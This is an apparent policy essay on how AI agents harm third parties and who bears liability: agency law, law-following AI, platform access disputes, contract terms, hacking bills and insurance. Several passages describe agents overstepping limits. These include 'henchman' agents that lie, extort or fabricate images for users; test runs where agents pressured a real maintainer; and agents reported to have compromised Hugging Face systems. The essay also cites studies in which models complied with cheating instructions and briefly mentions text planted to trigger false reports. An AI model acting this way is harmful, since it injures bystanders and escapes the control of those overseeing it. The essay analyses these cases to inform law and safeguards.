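A program could pass every test of loyalty to Maya and still harm her colleague. Suppose the colleague has booked the last cheap seat on the flight Maya prefers. The program could serve Maya well by cancelling that booking and giving her the seat. The colleague gave no permission and sees no log, so she may not learn of the cancellation until she reaches the check-in desk.

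Agency law does consider outsiders. Desai and Riedl quote the *Restatement*'s description of agency as a relationship that usually involves an agent, a principal and the third parties the agent deals with. The seller of the $840 ticket fits that description, but the colleague fits it less well because the program never dealt with her. A seller can ask whom a program represents and refuse to do business with it, while the colleague had no chance to do either.

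Builders of AI agents know that agents can harm outsiders. In Shi and DiFranzo's audit, 30 of the 63 documents clearly described effects on third parties, but they rarely explained how those people would learn about an agent's action or challenge it.

### What the colleague needs

She needs notice first. The airline is best placed to give it, because it has her contact details and the provider may not know who she is. The message should say that software acting for someone else on the booking cancelled her seat, and give the deadline for objecting. People would ignore such messages if companies sent them about every act, so companies should probably send them only when an agent takes something from a person, commits her to something or speaks in her name.

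She also needs an identifier for the act, such as "task-83120, action 5", so that she can refer to the cancellation without seeing Maya's instructions. Some organisation also has to answer for the cancellation. Shi and DiFranzo describe how this can fail when several companies are involved. A model developer may document its safeguards while a deployer gives the agent far too much access, or a tool supplier may carry out a change without keeping the identifier. A sensible rule would be for the airline, which has a contract with the colleague, to take her complaint and settle the matter with the provider afterwards.

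Finally, she needs a way to seek correction as an outsider. Shi and DiFranzo want public contact points to lead to the record of the act, not to a general feedback queue. Nobody should need access to Maya's program or original prompt to complain about the act.

Better permissions would prevent some of these complaints. Shi and DiFranzo propose that permissions name people as well as resources, since access to a customer's account does not give authority over every traveller on it. Under this rule, the airline would have asked the colleague before cancelling.

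### How a challenge would run

For the cancelled seat, a procedure might have these steps:

1. The airline cancels the seat, sends the colleague a notice with the reference number, and keeps the seat off sale for 24 hours.
2. The colleague objects. She only has to say that she did not agree.
3. The airline extends the hold and tells the provider to preserve the log entries for that reference number.
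4. The provider reports what authority the program had. Maya's mandate covered one new booking and no changes to existing ones.
5. An airline employee with the power to reverse the cancellation decides the complaint before the flight leaves, and gives reasons.
6. The airline restores the seat or finds an equivalent one. If it can do neither, the question becomes one of compensation.
7. If the colleague disagrees with the decision, she takes the same reference number to a regulator or court.

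The airline can't always settle a complaint by checking whether the program kept to its mandate. If Maya had allowed changes to the shared booking, the program would have followed her instructions, but she may have had no right to cancel another person's seat. But Maya might have been organising the trip for an employer that had paid for both tickets and wanted only one person to go. The airline should then uphold the cancellation, so it can't restore a seat just because somebody objects.

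Holding the seat for a day may cost the airline a sale, and asking the colleague beforehand would often be cheaper. If a program has sent a message in the colleague's name, the best correction may be a second message to the same people. Effects can also spread between companies. For example, a hotel that learns of the cancellation might give away the colleague's room before the airline restores the seat.

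Shi and DiFranzo suggest testing such a procedure with interviews and complaint audits, which would show whether affected people receive notice, understand it, find the responsible company and get a correction.

### When loyalty does the harm

An agent that served only its user's interests would keep causing complaints of this kind. It might hold tables at six restaurants until Maya chose one, invent a death in the family to get her a refund, or threaten a hotel with false reviews. A human assistant might well refuse to do the last two, out of conscience or fear of getting caught.

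*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI henchman" for an agent that breaks the law whenever this serves its user. A drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop could expose the cargo, and a henchman would likewise obey a law when breaking it would do its user more harm than good. If detection was unlikely, it would have no other reason to obey.

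Criminals might prefer AI henchmen, agents that break the law for their users, to human accomplices. An agent would not testify in exchange for a lighter sentence, and its owner could erase its memory. It could also hide its crimes from its user, who could then plausibly deny knowing about them. In one of O'Keefe and colleagues' scenarios, set in 2028, a criminal group's agent finds a 16-year-old in an online chat whose cryptocurrency has risen from $1,000 to over $100,000. It fabricates compromising images of him and extorts $90,000. O'Keefe and colleagues also expect some demand for henchmen among ordinary people, since many might not mind if their agents broke the law in small ways for them.

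O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to be loyal only within the law. A law-following agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. Earlier proposals mostly involved translating a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues instead rely on language models' ability to read statutes and court decisions, and to consult a lawyer in hard cases.

The law-following AI proposal would have the law impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) identifies this as the proposal's central innovation. Imposing duties on agents seems to conflict with the principle that a person or an organisation must always answer for an agent. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that some participants feared it would deflect attention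 from developers.

The conflict is smaller in practice because, under the original proposal, the duty on the software would work as a design requirement, and people and companies would still pay for breaches. Fines and lawsuits would discourage people from building or using henchmen. Anyone deploying an agent in a high-stakes setting, especially government, would first have to show that it followed the law.

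### Which laws, and how certain?

O'Keefe and colleagues would begin with the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and with basic tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. They think the case for the requirement is strongest for agents that exercise government power, because officials' legal immunities weaken the threat of later lawsuits. They are unsure when it is justified for other agents.

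An agent that refused only seriously illegal acts might still cancel the colleague's seat, which may breach the airline's terms but is far less serious than extortion. It might also hold six restaurant tables, which is normally legal. Designing agents to follow the law could protect people from the worst things a loyal agent might do, but people would still need to be told about everyday harms and have a way to get them corrected.

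A longer list of laws would cover more of these harms but create other problems. The workshop report notes that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. Automatic compliance could also apply rules more strictly than legislators ever expected. And an agent that learns that men commit more violent crime than women might refuse a man's request that it would accept from a woman, which could itself break discrimination law.

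The agent will often be unsure whether an act is legal, and a single threshold for refusing works badly. If it refused only when an act was more likely illegal than legal, it would go ahead with an act that had a 30% chance of being extortion but refuse one that had a 60% chance of being a trivial labelling offence. The probability of illegality at which the agent refuses should therefore be lower for more serious harms. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that an agent should sometimes be able to do something that may be illegal, partly because some disobedience helps legal systems develop.

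Someone also has to decide what the law means. The agent could predict how a court would rule, as American federal judges do when they apply state law that the state's own courts have not settled. It would have to ignore the possibility of bribing the judge or hiding evidence, since these might change the verdict but would not make the act legal. This method helps little with government decisions that are unlikely to reach a court.

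One judge's unusual interpretation of a law could change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes over interpretation to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. Without an arrangement like this, developers largely decide which laws their agents follow, because they train the agents and write their instructions.

### Should the agent report its user?

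A law-following agent, as O'Keefe and colleagues define it, refuses to break the law but does not have to report anyone. Refusal may not prevent a crime, because the user can try an agent that will comply. Reporting the user could help, but reports are unreliable because serious crimes are rare among the things people ask for.

Suppose that 100 requests in a million are for help with a serious crime, and that an agent recognises 95 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the innocent requests. It would make 95 correct reports and 9,999 false ones, so more than 99% of the people it reported would be innocent. These figures are invented, but any detector with a similar error rate would have this problem.

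It would be safer for an agent to refuse a harmful request, say why and leave a record that a court could demand than to report the user. A mistaken report could expose private messages to the police or get someone fired, while a mistaken refusal usually just delays the user. An attacker could also plant text in a document to make an agent report the person reading it. If someone's life seemed to be in danger, a trained person at the provider could review the case before contacting anyone.

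### Do people cheat more through machines?

The henchman argument assumes that people will ask machines to do things they would not do themselves. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested this in a series of experiments. In the first, 597 participants privately observed ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest participant would make 35 cents on average, and one who always reported a six would make 60.

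Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others delegated the reports to a machine in one of three ways. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary by the institute that led the research, honesty depended heavily on how people gave their instructions:

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
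|---|---:|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Trained the machine on data from an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest player | About 50% |
| Chose a setting between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

The last result is hard to interpret because those participants both delegated the task and gave vaguer instructions. They could move a slider towards profit without naming a false number. The second row isolates the effect of delegation better, because those participants had to spell out every lie. About a quarter of them were still dishonest, compared with 5% of those who reported for themselves.

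The researchers found only some evidence that people ask for more dishonesty from a language model than from a human assistant. Participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a model or a person, in both the die-roll task and a game where they could evade tax by under-reporting their income.

Machines and people differed much more in whether they obeyed. When asked to cheat fully on the die rolls, GPT-4 complied 93% of the time and human agents 42%. In the tax game, the rates were 61% and 26%. The human agents could earn a bonus for doing what the instructions intended, so many of them gave up money to stay honest. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 also complied more often than people did. The same summary's list of key points gives a lower range for people, 25–40%, without explaining the difference.

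The researchers also tried safeguards, from general encouragement of ethical behavior to explicit bans on cheating in the particular task. They placed some in the system's standing instructions and some in the user's message. An explicit ban in the user's message worked best, but a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to include one. A provider could add the ban automatically, but would have to foresee each kind of cheating.

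This is awkward for law-following AI, which depends on a general disposition to obey the law. But the experiment added instructions to finished models, while O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build in that disposition from the start.

All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence of how often current agents would comply. The payday-loan test by Wu and colleagues suggests that newer models still differ widely in which harmful instructions they refuse, though it tested whether models would obey a company at the user's expense, not whether they would cheat for a user.

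### Harm that nobody requested

Refusing bad orders doesn't help if an agent chooses a harmful method by itself. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on 122 runs it had carried out in July. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet, including pressure on a real software maintainer.

The 19 actions occurred in 10 runs, about 8% of the total. Some later accounts treat them as 19 separate runs, which would nearly double the rate to 16%. Neither figure measures how often agents do this in everyday use, because test runs are not a sample of ordinary tasks.

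Like Maya's colleague, the maintainer was affected by an agent acting on someone else's task. Law-following design might not have prevented this, since pressuring someone is often legal. A person in that position needs to know that the messages come from an agent and who can stop it.

### When may a website refuse an agent?

Websites are third parties too. An agent uses a site's servers, can see data about other customers, and may ignore the advertisements that pay for the site. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon argued that the agent accessed its site without Amazon's permission and was disguised as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that the customer's permission was enough.

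In March 2026 a federal district court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, reasoning that Comet had permission from customers, but not from Amazon, to enter the customers' accounts. An appeals court put the injunction on hold the same month, and neither ruling decided the case.

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) treat this kind of conflict as a question of who should control how a customer uses an existing account. They define a delegation right as a user's right to have an agent do what she may already do herself. She must be able to revoke the agent's authority, and the agent may not exceed her permissions. The right would not protect an agent that bypassed security checks, ignored limits on how often it could make requests or exposed other people's data.

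In the model, a user, an agent provider and a platform invest first and bargain over the gains later. The model divides the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average value it adds across all the orders in which the parties could join. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why control matters. Suppose an agent creates $100 of value, and the provider must first spend $40 to adapt it to the platform.

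If the platform can veto the agent, all three parties must agree before it can be used, and each gets a third. The provider would spend $40 to build the agent and receive only $33, so it doesn't build it. Economists call this a hold-up problem. If the user controls access, she and the provider no longer need the platform's consent and get $50 each. The provider then builds the agent, even if the agent does $70 of harm to others. Under what Zhang and Xu call certified delegation, the platform must admit agents that meet a safety standard and can refuse the rest. In the example, meeting the standard costs another $5 and reduces the harm to $10.

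| Who controls access | Provider's share | Provider's cost | Harm to others | Net gain to everyone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Platform | $33 | $40, so it does not build | $0 | $0 |
| User | $50 | $40 | $70 | −$10 |
| Certification | $50 | $45 | $10 | $45 |

Certification works best here because a cheap standard prevents most of the harm. If compliance cost $15, the provider would not build the agent. Zhang and Xu also find that platform control can be better where privacy or harm to third parties matters most, as on a private social network. User control can be better where most of the value comes from the user and the agent. Their simulations illustrate the model and do not estimate the effects of any real dispute.

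On their account, a platform may refuse an agent that is unsafe or that the user has not authorised, but it may not refuse one that meets the standard just because it is automated. If Amazon is right that Comet posed as an ordinary browser, Comet would probably fail the standard, since a site can hardly audit an agent it cannot recognise.

A platform's security objection to agents is more likely to be a pretext when the platform refuses even agents that identify themselves and stay within agreed limits, or when it exempts its own agents. Amazon's "Buy for Me" agent shops on other companies' websites, which makes it harder for Amazon to argue that shopping agents are inherently unsafe. Zhang and Xu include lost advertising revenue among the legitimate reasons to regulate agents. But that loss is commercial, and a platform could charge agents for access instead of calling it a security risk.

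If Amazon certified the agents, it would regain its veto over them, and if providers certified their own agents, the standard would mean little. The AI AGENT Act would legally require platforms to give agents access. Any such requirement should still allow narrow refusals. An airline could let Maya's program search and buy like any customer, but refuse to cancel another traveller's seat until that traveller agreed.

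## Who pays and who repairs the harm

Suppose the airline has already resold the colleague's seat, and she pays $350 more for another flight. Maya is $240 over her limit. Neither can sue the program, so each needs to find a person or company that is legally liable for the loss. The main grounds for a claim are contract, negligence, vicarious liability and product liability.

### Contract

A contract claim needs a binding promise, a breach and a resulting loss. Such a claim is difficult for Maya because she seems to have made a contract with the seller herself. As Dickinson Wright explains, nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which an "electronic agent" can bind its user to a deal that no human reviewed. The Act lets people escape only some mistakes they make themselves when dealing with someone else's program, such as typing 10 instead of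 1 on a site that gives no chance to correct it. This exception doesn't clearly cover an error by the buyer's own program.

Maya could also claim against the provider if it promised that the program would respect her limit. But the provider wrote the contract, so it probably promised very little. The colleague has a contract only with the airline, whose conditions may let anyone with the booking code change the booking.

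### Negligence and the Air Canada case

A person can sue for negligence even if the defendant promised her nothing. She has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, was less careful than a reasonable person in its position would have been, and so caused a loss that the law compensates.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which covers careless statements that someone reasonably relies on. It did not enforce the chatbot's promise as a contract, though people often cite the case as if it had. Air Canada owed Jake Moffatt a duty of care and had not done enough to make its chatbot accurate. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the airline's website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest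 and fees.

The decision helps customers who rely on a false statement from a company's own chatbot. It offers less guidance when an agent causes harm without stating anything false, or when the injured person never dealt with the company.

Maya's colleague is in that position, and her loss is purely financial. Common-law courts are reluctant to make a careless stranger pay for such losses, because one mistake can cost many people money. She could claim more easily for a physical injury than for a lost seat. She would also have to show what a reasonable provider would have done, and there is no settled professional standard for AI agents.

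### Vicarious liability and the Workday case

Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer chose, trained and supervised them carefully. This normally requires a person who committed the wrong, but software cannot be negligent in the legal sense, and the *Restatement* treats it as its user's instrument.

Dickinson Wright considers the instrument rule bad for companies, since a business can't claim that its own tool acted independently. This argument is convincing for purchases and statements, which count as the business's own. It is less clearly so for accidents, because someone who uses a tool is usually liable only for using it carelessly. A company that tested its agent thoroughly might therefore owe nothing for harm that it would have had to pay for if an employee had caused it.

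*Mobley v. Workday* concerned a different kind of agent, though it is sometimes taken to fill this gap. Derek Mobley, who is Black, is over 40 and has a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software. He alleged that the software discriminated against him. Workday replied that it only supplied software and made no hiring decisions.

In July 2024 a federal court in California let part of the case proceed. It accepted that Workday, the company and not its program, could be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, the employers had given it the job of rejecting applicants. The court did not find that Workday had discriminated. It relied on employment statutes that extend to an employer's agents, and Maya's colleague has no comparable statute to rely on.

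### Product liability and the EU's new rules

A product liability claim requires a defect in a product's manufacture, design or warnings. Under strict liability, the claimant doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. But American courts often judge a design by whether the maker could have used a reasonable, safer one, so design cases still involve much of the same argument about carelessness.

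Courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company proceed. Congress could settle the question by passing the AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin. The bill would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley.

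The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The manufacturer is liable for a defect without proof of fault, and can remain liable for defects that its later updates introduce. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or its causal role once the claimant shows that it is likely. Companies cannot exclude this liability by contract.

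Maya would still get nothing under the Directive if she lived in Europe, because it does not cover purely financial losses such as her $240. It covers death, personal injury, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work, such as family photographs. A company whose agent deleted its customer files could not claim. The Directive also excludes open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity, so people who run such agents at home may have no manufacturer to claim against.

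### Terms that return the loss to the customer

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, apply to its agents, including a feature called "dots". The terms read, "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." Users must set clear instructions and limits, supervise the agent as closely as the task warrants, and monitor their accounts. They are also responsible for transactions made on their behalf and must take payment errors to their bank or payment provider.

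A separate clause covers apps that connect ChatGPT to other services: "You are solely responsible for the actions you take using Apps". Both clauses are open to dispute. If an agent spends $840 despite a $600 limit, its user could deny that she took the action or that the agent was acting on her behalf. OpenAI could reply that she connected the account and failed to supervise the agent.

Contracts for business customers cap what the customer can recover from the AI company. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 makes the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and limits each side's total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, with exceptions that include gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require the customer to judge whether an output suits its purpose and where a person should review it. They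 have a similar twelve-month cap, which also applies to claims for negligence and strict product liability.

Meta's new terms for businesses, due to take effect on 30 October 2026, make businesses "solely responsible" for AI features and the resulting content. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* describes a business whose WhatsApp agent misstates its refund policy. The business may face the customer's claim and also have to pay Meta's legal costs, because Meta requires businesses to cover its losses from claims arising from their agents.

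A liability cap binds only those who agreed to it, so an injured third party can still sue the provider for the full loss. If an indemnity applies, the provider can recover the money from its business customer. In a case like Moffatt's, the airline would pay the passenger, and its contract with the software supplier would determine whether it could get any of the money back.

Compensation for small losses also depends on whether customers find them worth pursuing. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older contract, allow individual claims in small-claims court but otherwise require arbitration and forbid class actions. If a thousand customers lost $240 each, every one of them would have to bring a separate claim, though the terms provide for grouping similar arbitrations.

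Companies that deal with other people's agents write similar rules. According to *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk*, a blog post by the security company PromptArmor, the bank Chase holds whoever deploys an agent responsible for its errors even if it "exceeds the authority you gave it". The web-hosting company Vercel says in *Updates to legal terms June 2026* (2026) that customers are bound by the actions of tools they have authorised. OpenAI could therefore send Maya to her bank, and the bank could tell her that she is responsible for the mistake.

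Providers have reasons to limit their liability. A model developer sells the same service to a poetry club and a brokerage, cannot see what each does with it, and could not charge a low monthly fee if it had to cover unlimited losses. But Reworked, a trade publication, argues that the standard disclaimers made sense when a person reviewed every output before acting on it, whereas an agent acts without that review.

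The terms can also change. When OpenAI launched a service for businesses in November 2026, it required them to give up certain legal claims. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that lawyers feared this could stop publishers suing over content on their websites. On 18 November, hours after Digiday contacted it, OpenAI narrowed the clause to claims arising from a business's own agent. Loyal Agents, a research project that compared providers' terms in April 2026, points out that a company that builds an agent on someone else's model can offer better terms than the model developer. For example, Maya's provider could promise to refund any purchase above her limit, even if its own supplier disclaims liability.

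### Who will pay for the fix?

An invented example shows why it matters who bears the loss. A provider handles 100,000 bookings a year, one per customer, and its program overspends by $240 on 1% of them. A better check would cost the provider $100,000 and cut the error rate to 0.4%.

| | Without the fix | With the fix |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bookings that go wrong | 1,000 | 400 |
| Losses from those bookings | $240,000 | $96,000 |
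| Cost of the fix | $0 | $100,000 |
| Total cost | $240,000 | $196,000 |

The fix costs $100,000 and prevents $144,000 of losses, so it is worth buying. A provider that bears all the losses will buy it, but one that bears half would save only $72,000 and will not, even though the fix would leave everyone together $44,000 better off. The provider has to bear more than about 69% of the losses ($100,000 ÷ $144,000) for the fix to save it money.

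A liability cap can easily push the provider's share below that. If Maya pays $10 a month and the provider caps its liability at twelve months' fees, she can recover at most $120, half of her $240 loss. If only one customer in five claims the full loss, the fix saves the provider just $28,800.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing liability on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. In this case, that is the provider. If comparing each booking with the other offers took $3 worth of a customer's time, customers would spend $300,000 worth of time to avoid at most $240,000 of losses. The provider can do better for $100,000. Cheong and colleagues rely on the same idea when they propose placing liability on whoever can best manage the risk.

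Negligence law can give the same result. American judges sometimes apply a formula from a 1947 case about a barge, under which a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. By that formula, a provider that failed to spend $100,000 to prevent $144,000 of expected losses would be careless. But the court would need the provider's error rates and the price of the fix, and Maya would not have these figures, though the provider would. The court would not need them if the provider had to pay for every such error.

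In principle, customers should be willing to pay for the fix themselves, since it costs $1 a booking and saves each of them an average of $1.44, but they would have to know that this provider's program made fewer mistakes than its rivals' programs. The colleague could not make this bargain because she is not a customer.

### When the provider should not pay

Full refunds give users less reason to be careful. Suppose half of the 400 remaining errors come from customers who typed the wrong limit, and each customer could catch the mistake with a quick check that takes 20 cents' worth of time. If every customer checked, it would cost $20,000 in total and prevent $48,000 of losses, but customers who expect a refund have little reason to check. Courts already deal with this problem by reducing an injured person's compensation to reflect her share of the fault. They should be slow to do so when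 the user only approved a misleading prompt, or approved one prompt among hundreds.

Small developers are a harder case because the volunteer who maintains an open-source agent may be able to fix a flaw more cheaply than anyone else but be unable to pay for the damage. Holding the volunteer liable could make them quit without compensating anyone. Strict rules might also leave users with fewer providers, since large companies can absorb lawsuits more easily than small developers can. One answer is to place liability on companies that earn money from the agent and require them to carry insurance.

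Some failures are impossible to foresee, and liability cannot make a company prevent them. The EU's Directive partly reflects this by giving manufacturers a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may choose not to allow it. When the defence succeeds, the injured person bears the loss. Holding companies liable for such defects anyway would make them pay for testing that might reveal new kinds of failure, but it might also keep useful agents off the market.

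Views of which harms are foreseeable change quickly. OpenAI has acknowledged that in July 2026 its agents compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code. After that incident, developers of similar agents would struggle to argue that hacking by their agents was unforeseeable.

### An agent that hacks

Hacking laws fit AI agents badly because legislators wrote them for people who meant to break in. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and lets victims sue if they lose at least $5,000. But an agent may break into a server because that is the quickest way to finish its task, without the knowledge of the company running the agent. Dickinson Wright identifies this lack of intent as the main obstacle to such claims.

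A lawsuit in California may test how large the obstacle is. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI under the state's computer fraud and unfair competition laws, arguing that the company can't escape the consequences by blaming an AI. OpenAI is contesting the claim. It points to its published technical report and its decisions to slow development and hold back a model that failed its safety standards.

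Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill on 1 October 2026 that would replace the question of intent with questions about knowledge and precautions. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the AI Agent Accountability Act has separate tests for the two kinds of company:

- **Operators**, who run the agent, would be liable if they knowingly ran one that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking.
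- **Developers** would be liable, under both civil and criminal law, if they knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards.

Federal and state attorneys general could also go to court to stop either of them. Murphy said the heads of large AI companies would have to develop AI responsibly or face prison.

MeriTalk's summary uses "recklessly" to describe what the agent does, so a court would have to decide what recklessness means for software. Hawley's own account, which attributes the recklessness to a person, makes more sense. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he wrote before the announcement that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". Lawmakers could also treat the agent's apparent aim as the company's intent, much as the law attributes an employee's knowledge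 to an employer. That would make hacking easier to prosecute without giving software legal personality, but a court could then convict a company that had taken every sensible precaution.

Whether a precaution is "reasonable" also depends on whether it is possible. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told senators on 30 September that agents work too fast, and in too great a volume, for people to supervise them in detail, and that companies use other AI systems to monitor them (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). A court could hardly require a person to watch every step, but it could require access controls that work without human supervision.

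The bill would not help Maya or her colleague, because a program that overspends or cancels a seat has not hacked anything. Other proposals are broader. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* would create liability for developers and deployers, and it includes a title on "unconscionable liability limitations", which suggests it would restrict contract terms like those above. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Depending on its details, the act could help the colleague more than any rule about hacking.

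All of these are proposals. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley is at odds with much of his party and the White House, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI. In November, Dickinson Wright still described the AI Agent Accountability Act as a bill that might or might not pass.

### Repair before blame

A lawsuit takes months, and the colleague needs a seat before the plane leaves. Much of the repair can happen before anyone establishes fault.

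**Rollback** restores the earlier state of a file or account. The simplest method is to save a copy before the agent starts and put it back afterwards. This is risky for anything shared, because restoring Monday's copy of a booking would also erase a meal that another traveller ordered on Tuesday. Database engineers often use *compensating actions* instead. The software stores a way to reverse each step, and if the task fails, it reverses the completed steps from last to first. To rebook Maya, the program might reserve a new flight, cancel the old one and email the hotel. If the hotel is full, it would try to restore the old flight and then release the new one.

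The order of the steps determines how much the program can restore. It should reserve the new flight before it cancels the old one, since releasing a reservation is usually easier than recovering a cancelled seat. It should send any email last, because an email cannot truly be reversed. Few developers seem to plan for this, judging by the public documents that Shi and DiFranzo examined.

**Refunds** work when money can put things right. American rules have long required airlines to hold a fare or allow free cancellation for 24 hours if the customer books at least a week before departure. The rule does not apply to travel agencies, though, so it might not cover Maya's seller. Her provider could offer its own guarantee, paying customers first and settling with sellers and suppliers later. In the invented example, this would cost $2.40 a booking without the fix and $1.96 with it, including the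 dollar for the fix itself. The guarantee would therefore get Maya her money back quickly and give the provider an incentive to make the fix.

**Card disputes** were designed for other problems and may not cover a purchase made by an AI agent. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. Use is unauthorised only if whoever used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Maya gave the program her card, which may have created apparent authority, and she benefits if she takes the flight. Similarly, if a debit card customer gives someone else access to her account, the bank can treat that person's payments as authorised until she tells the bank that they no longer are.

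Customers can also dispute charges for goods that never arrived or did not match their description, but the seller delivered the ticket the program ordered. A signed mandate with a $600 limit would give Maya a much better argument, because the bank could see that the charge exceeded the limit.

**Apology and correction** matter when an agent has spoken in someone's name. If Maya's program told her whole team that the colleague had dropped out of the trip, repaying the fare would not repair the damage. A correction should go to everyone who received the original message, state plainly what was false and name the person or company responsible. Businesses sometimes avoid apologising because they fear a court will treat an apology as an admission of fault. British Columbia, where Moffatt brought his claim, is among the places that have passed laws to stop courts from doing so.

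Some harm cannot be undone. Nobody can make strangers forget the medical records an agent sent them, or let a passenger attend a funeral he has already missed. A company can still limit further damage, for example by replacing exposed passwords and account numbers, and money can partly compensate for the rest.

### What insurance can cover

An insurer can easily price mistakes that are frequent, small and independent of one another. In the invented example, the provider expects 1,000 bad bookings a year, and with only chance variation, the number would usually fall between about 940 and 1,060. The insurer would then pay out roughly $225,000 to $255,000 a year, so it could charge around $2.40 a booking plus its expenses and profit.

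Agents can also fail together. Suppose the program normally makes no mistakes, but each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty update makes it overspend on every booking. The average annual loss is still $240,000, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $24 million in a bad one. If a hundred insured companies use the same model, the same update could hit all of them at once, so adding more customers would not spread the risk.

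Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that adopts them can refuse to cover injury or property damage arising from generative AI under a business's general liability policy. Such a policy usually wouldn't cover Maya's loss anyway, because it is purely financial. Her provider would need separate cover for professional or technological errors.

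Many liability policies also exclude obligations that a business has only because it agreed to them in a contract. A shop that promised to indemnify Meta for its WhatsApp agent's mistakes might therefore not be covered. Policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing too, and the law in many places forbids insurance against criminal fines. If the AI Agent Accountability Act passed, executives could also face prison, which insurance can't cover.

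Specialist insurance exists, but it may not cover an AI system's ordinary mistakes. Since 2025 the start-up Armilla has offered a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays out when an AI system performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. If a program had always got 1% of its bookings wrong, those mistakes might not qualify because its performance had not declined. Insurers that do cover such mistakes can require spending limits, complete logs and gradual updates that reach a few hundred customers before the rest. If someone noticed a fault after an update had reached only 500 customers, the loss would be at most $120,000 instead of $24 million.

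## Outside supervision of agents and their providers

Suppose Maya's provider steers its customers as much as in the invented paired test, where the commission raised the partner's share of bookings from 12% to 30% and the partner's ticket cost $240 more. Customers would lose about $4.3 million over 100,000 bookings, but hardly any of them would have a reason to sue. Each steered customer would lose $240, too little to pay for much of a lawyer's time. She also couldn't show that she was steered, because 12 of every 30 customers with the partner's ticket would have bought it anyway. Somebody would have to examine many bookings together to detect the steering.

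Lawsuits also depend on somebody noticing a loss. A customer who never saw the $450 flight doesn't know there is anything to complain about, and the colleague may blame the airline. Where a provider's terms forbid class actions, customers can't easily pool small claims. A public supervisor can demand the provider's records, or run the paired test 400 times, at a cost that no customer would pay.

Supervisors have four main instruments. Registration identifies who runs an agent, certification tests the agent against a standard, audits examine how it behaved, and incident reports reveal failures that nobody was looking for.

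### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*, or AI AGENT Act, combines several of these instruments. He released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate as S. 5051 on 21 July. The details below follow the June draft. An analysis of the introduced bill by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the same main parts.

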